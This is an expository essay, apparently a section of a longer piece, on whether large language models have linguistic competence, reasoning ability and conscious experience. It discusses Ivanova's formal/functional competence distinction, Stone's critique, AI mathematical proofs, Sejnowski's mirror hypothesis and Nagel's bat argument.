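In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Formal competence is enough to recognize that "the soup have gone cold" is ungrammatical, but it takes functional competence to understand that "the soup has gone cold" may be a hint, or that it is an odd thing to say about gazpacho, which is served cold. Functional competence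 draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, and the ability to keep track of a situation and judge what other people want.

The distinction between formal and functional competence comes partly from the brain, where the language network contributes little to functional competence. Ivanova and colleagues judged in 2023 that language models had become very good at formal competence but remained patchy at functional competence. They warn against inferring thought from fluent grammar.

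Even formal competence is easy to test badly. One test compares the surprisal of alternative words (−log p, also the penalty used in training). If a model gives "has" a probability of 0.2 after "the soup" and "have" a probability of 0.001, their surprisals are about 1.6 and 6.9, so the model in effect treats "have" as the worse choice. Lupyan notes that models with only the first stage of training pass tests like this but seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Young children also use language long before they can make such judgements, so failing to make them is weak evidence of incompetence.

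The strongest reply to Ivanova and colleagues is that they judged the functional competence of the models available at the time. But the distinction between formal and functional competence can still hold even if models have since become good at both. They argued that to reason well, a model would need something beyond next-token prediction, either in its design or from its training, and later models did get additional training.

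### Results in mathematics

James V. Stone of the University of Sheffield made the firmer claim, in *AI versus the human brain* (2024), that predicting the next word, however accurately, could not provide the problem-solving that general intelligence demands. In one of Stone's examples, ChatGPT stated that Bell's theorem, a result in quantum physics, could be false, and repeated the error even after correctly defining a theorem.

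Two years later AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Language models solved many decades-old problems within a few months, according to Nautilus' *Looking for signs of intelligence in chatbots*. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to the *Smithsonian* report that Neuroskeptic links to.

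Nautilus attributes such advances to newer models trained through trial and error and in reasoning. Stone could therefore say that prediction alone did not produce them. But the claim was wrong as a forecast of what systems built on language models would be able to do.

These results are most directly relevant to competence, especially in formal reasoning. They are hard to reconcile with the view that models rearrange passages they have seen, since no training text contained the missing proofs. They also make it more likely that models have useful internal representations of mathematical structure, but confirming that would require examining the models' activity. They provide little evidence about whether a model would understand the hint about the soup.

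The proofs do not help with grounding either. A program can check a formal proof using only rules about symbols, without any information about what the symbols refer to. Mathematics is therefore the subject in which a system can get furthest using only the form of symbols, and a critic like Harnad could accept all the proofs and still keep his objection about grounding.

### Answers that mirror the questioner

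Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, proposed in 2023 that a model's apparent intelligence may reflect the intelligence of the person questioning it. According to a Salk Institute release (2023), emotional or philosophical input produces emotional or philosophical answers, which can frighten or confuse users. Sejnowski compares chatting with a model to riding a bicycle, which is wonderful for people who know how but ends in a crash for people who don't.

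A model's probabilities for the next word depend on the text so far, and in human writing a solemn question usually gets a solemn answer. Two people can therefore interview the same model and form opposite opinions of it, each supported by a transcript.

The mathematical results are the best evidence against the stronger form of Sejnowski's proposal, because someone who asks for a proof that nobody has found cannot have supplied it. Zimmerman and colleagues' translation tasks also had fixed answers that did not depend on how clever the examiner seemed. Sejnowski's idea is more convincing for tone, opinions and self-description than for problem-solving, and it is a good reason to distrust casual interviews as evidence either way.

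### Conscious experience

The mirror causes the most trouble when a model describes itself. A user who asks whether the sentence about the soup stirs any memories may get a moving reply. But the training text is full of people describing their experiences, so a model could produce that reply whether or not it had experiences of its own. People also judge programs generously. Stone recalls that many ELIZA users credited it with empathy.

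Stone takes the opposite view of ChatGPT, saying that without input it is like a brick. A brain stays active after a conversation ends, whereas the model stops. This difference is real, but it shows at most that the model experiences nothing between replies. It does not show whether the model experiences anything while it is running, just as dreamless sleep does not show that a person experiences nothing when awake.

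Nagel's argument is one reason to think better tests of behaviour may not help. People can infer that a bat probably has some experience, because it shares an evolutionary history with them and has a similar nervous system, even if they can't tell what that experience is like. A language model has neither in common with people, so the case for experience would have to rest on its words and internal activity. There is no accepted theory of which physical processes produce experience, so nobody knows what to look for in that activity.
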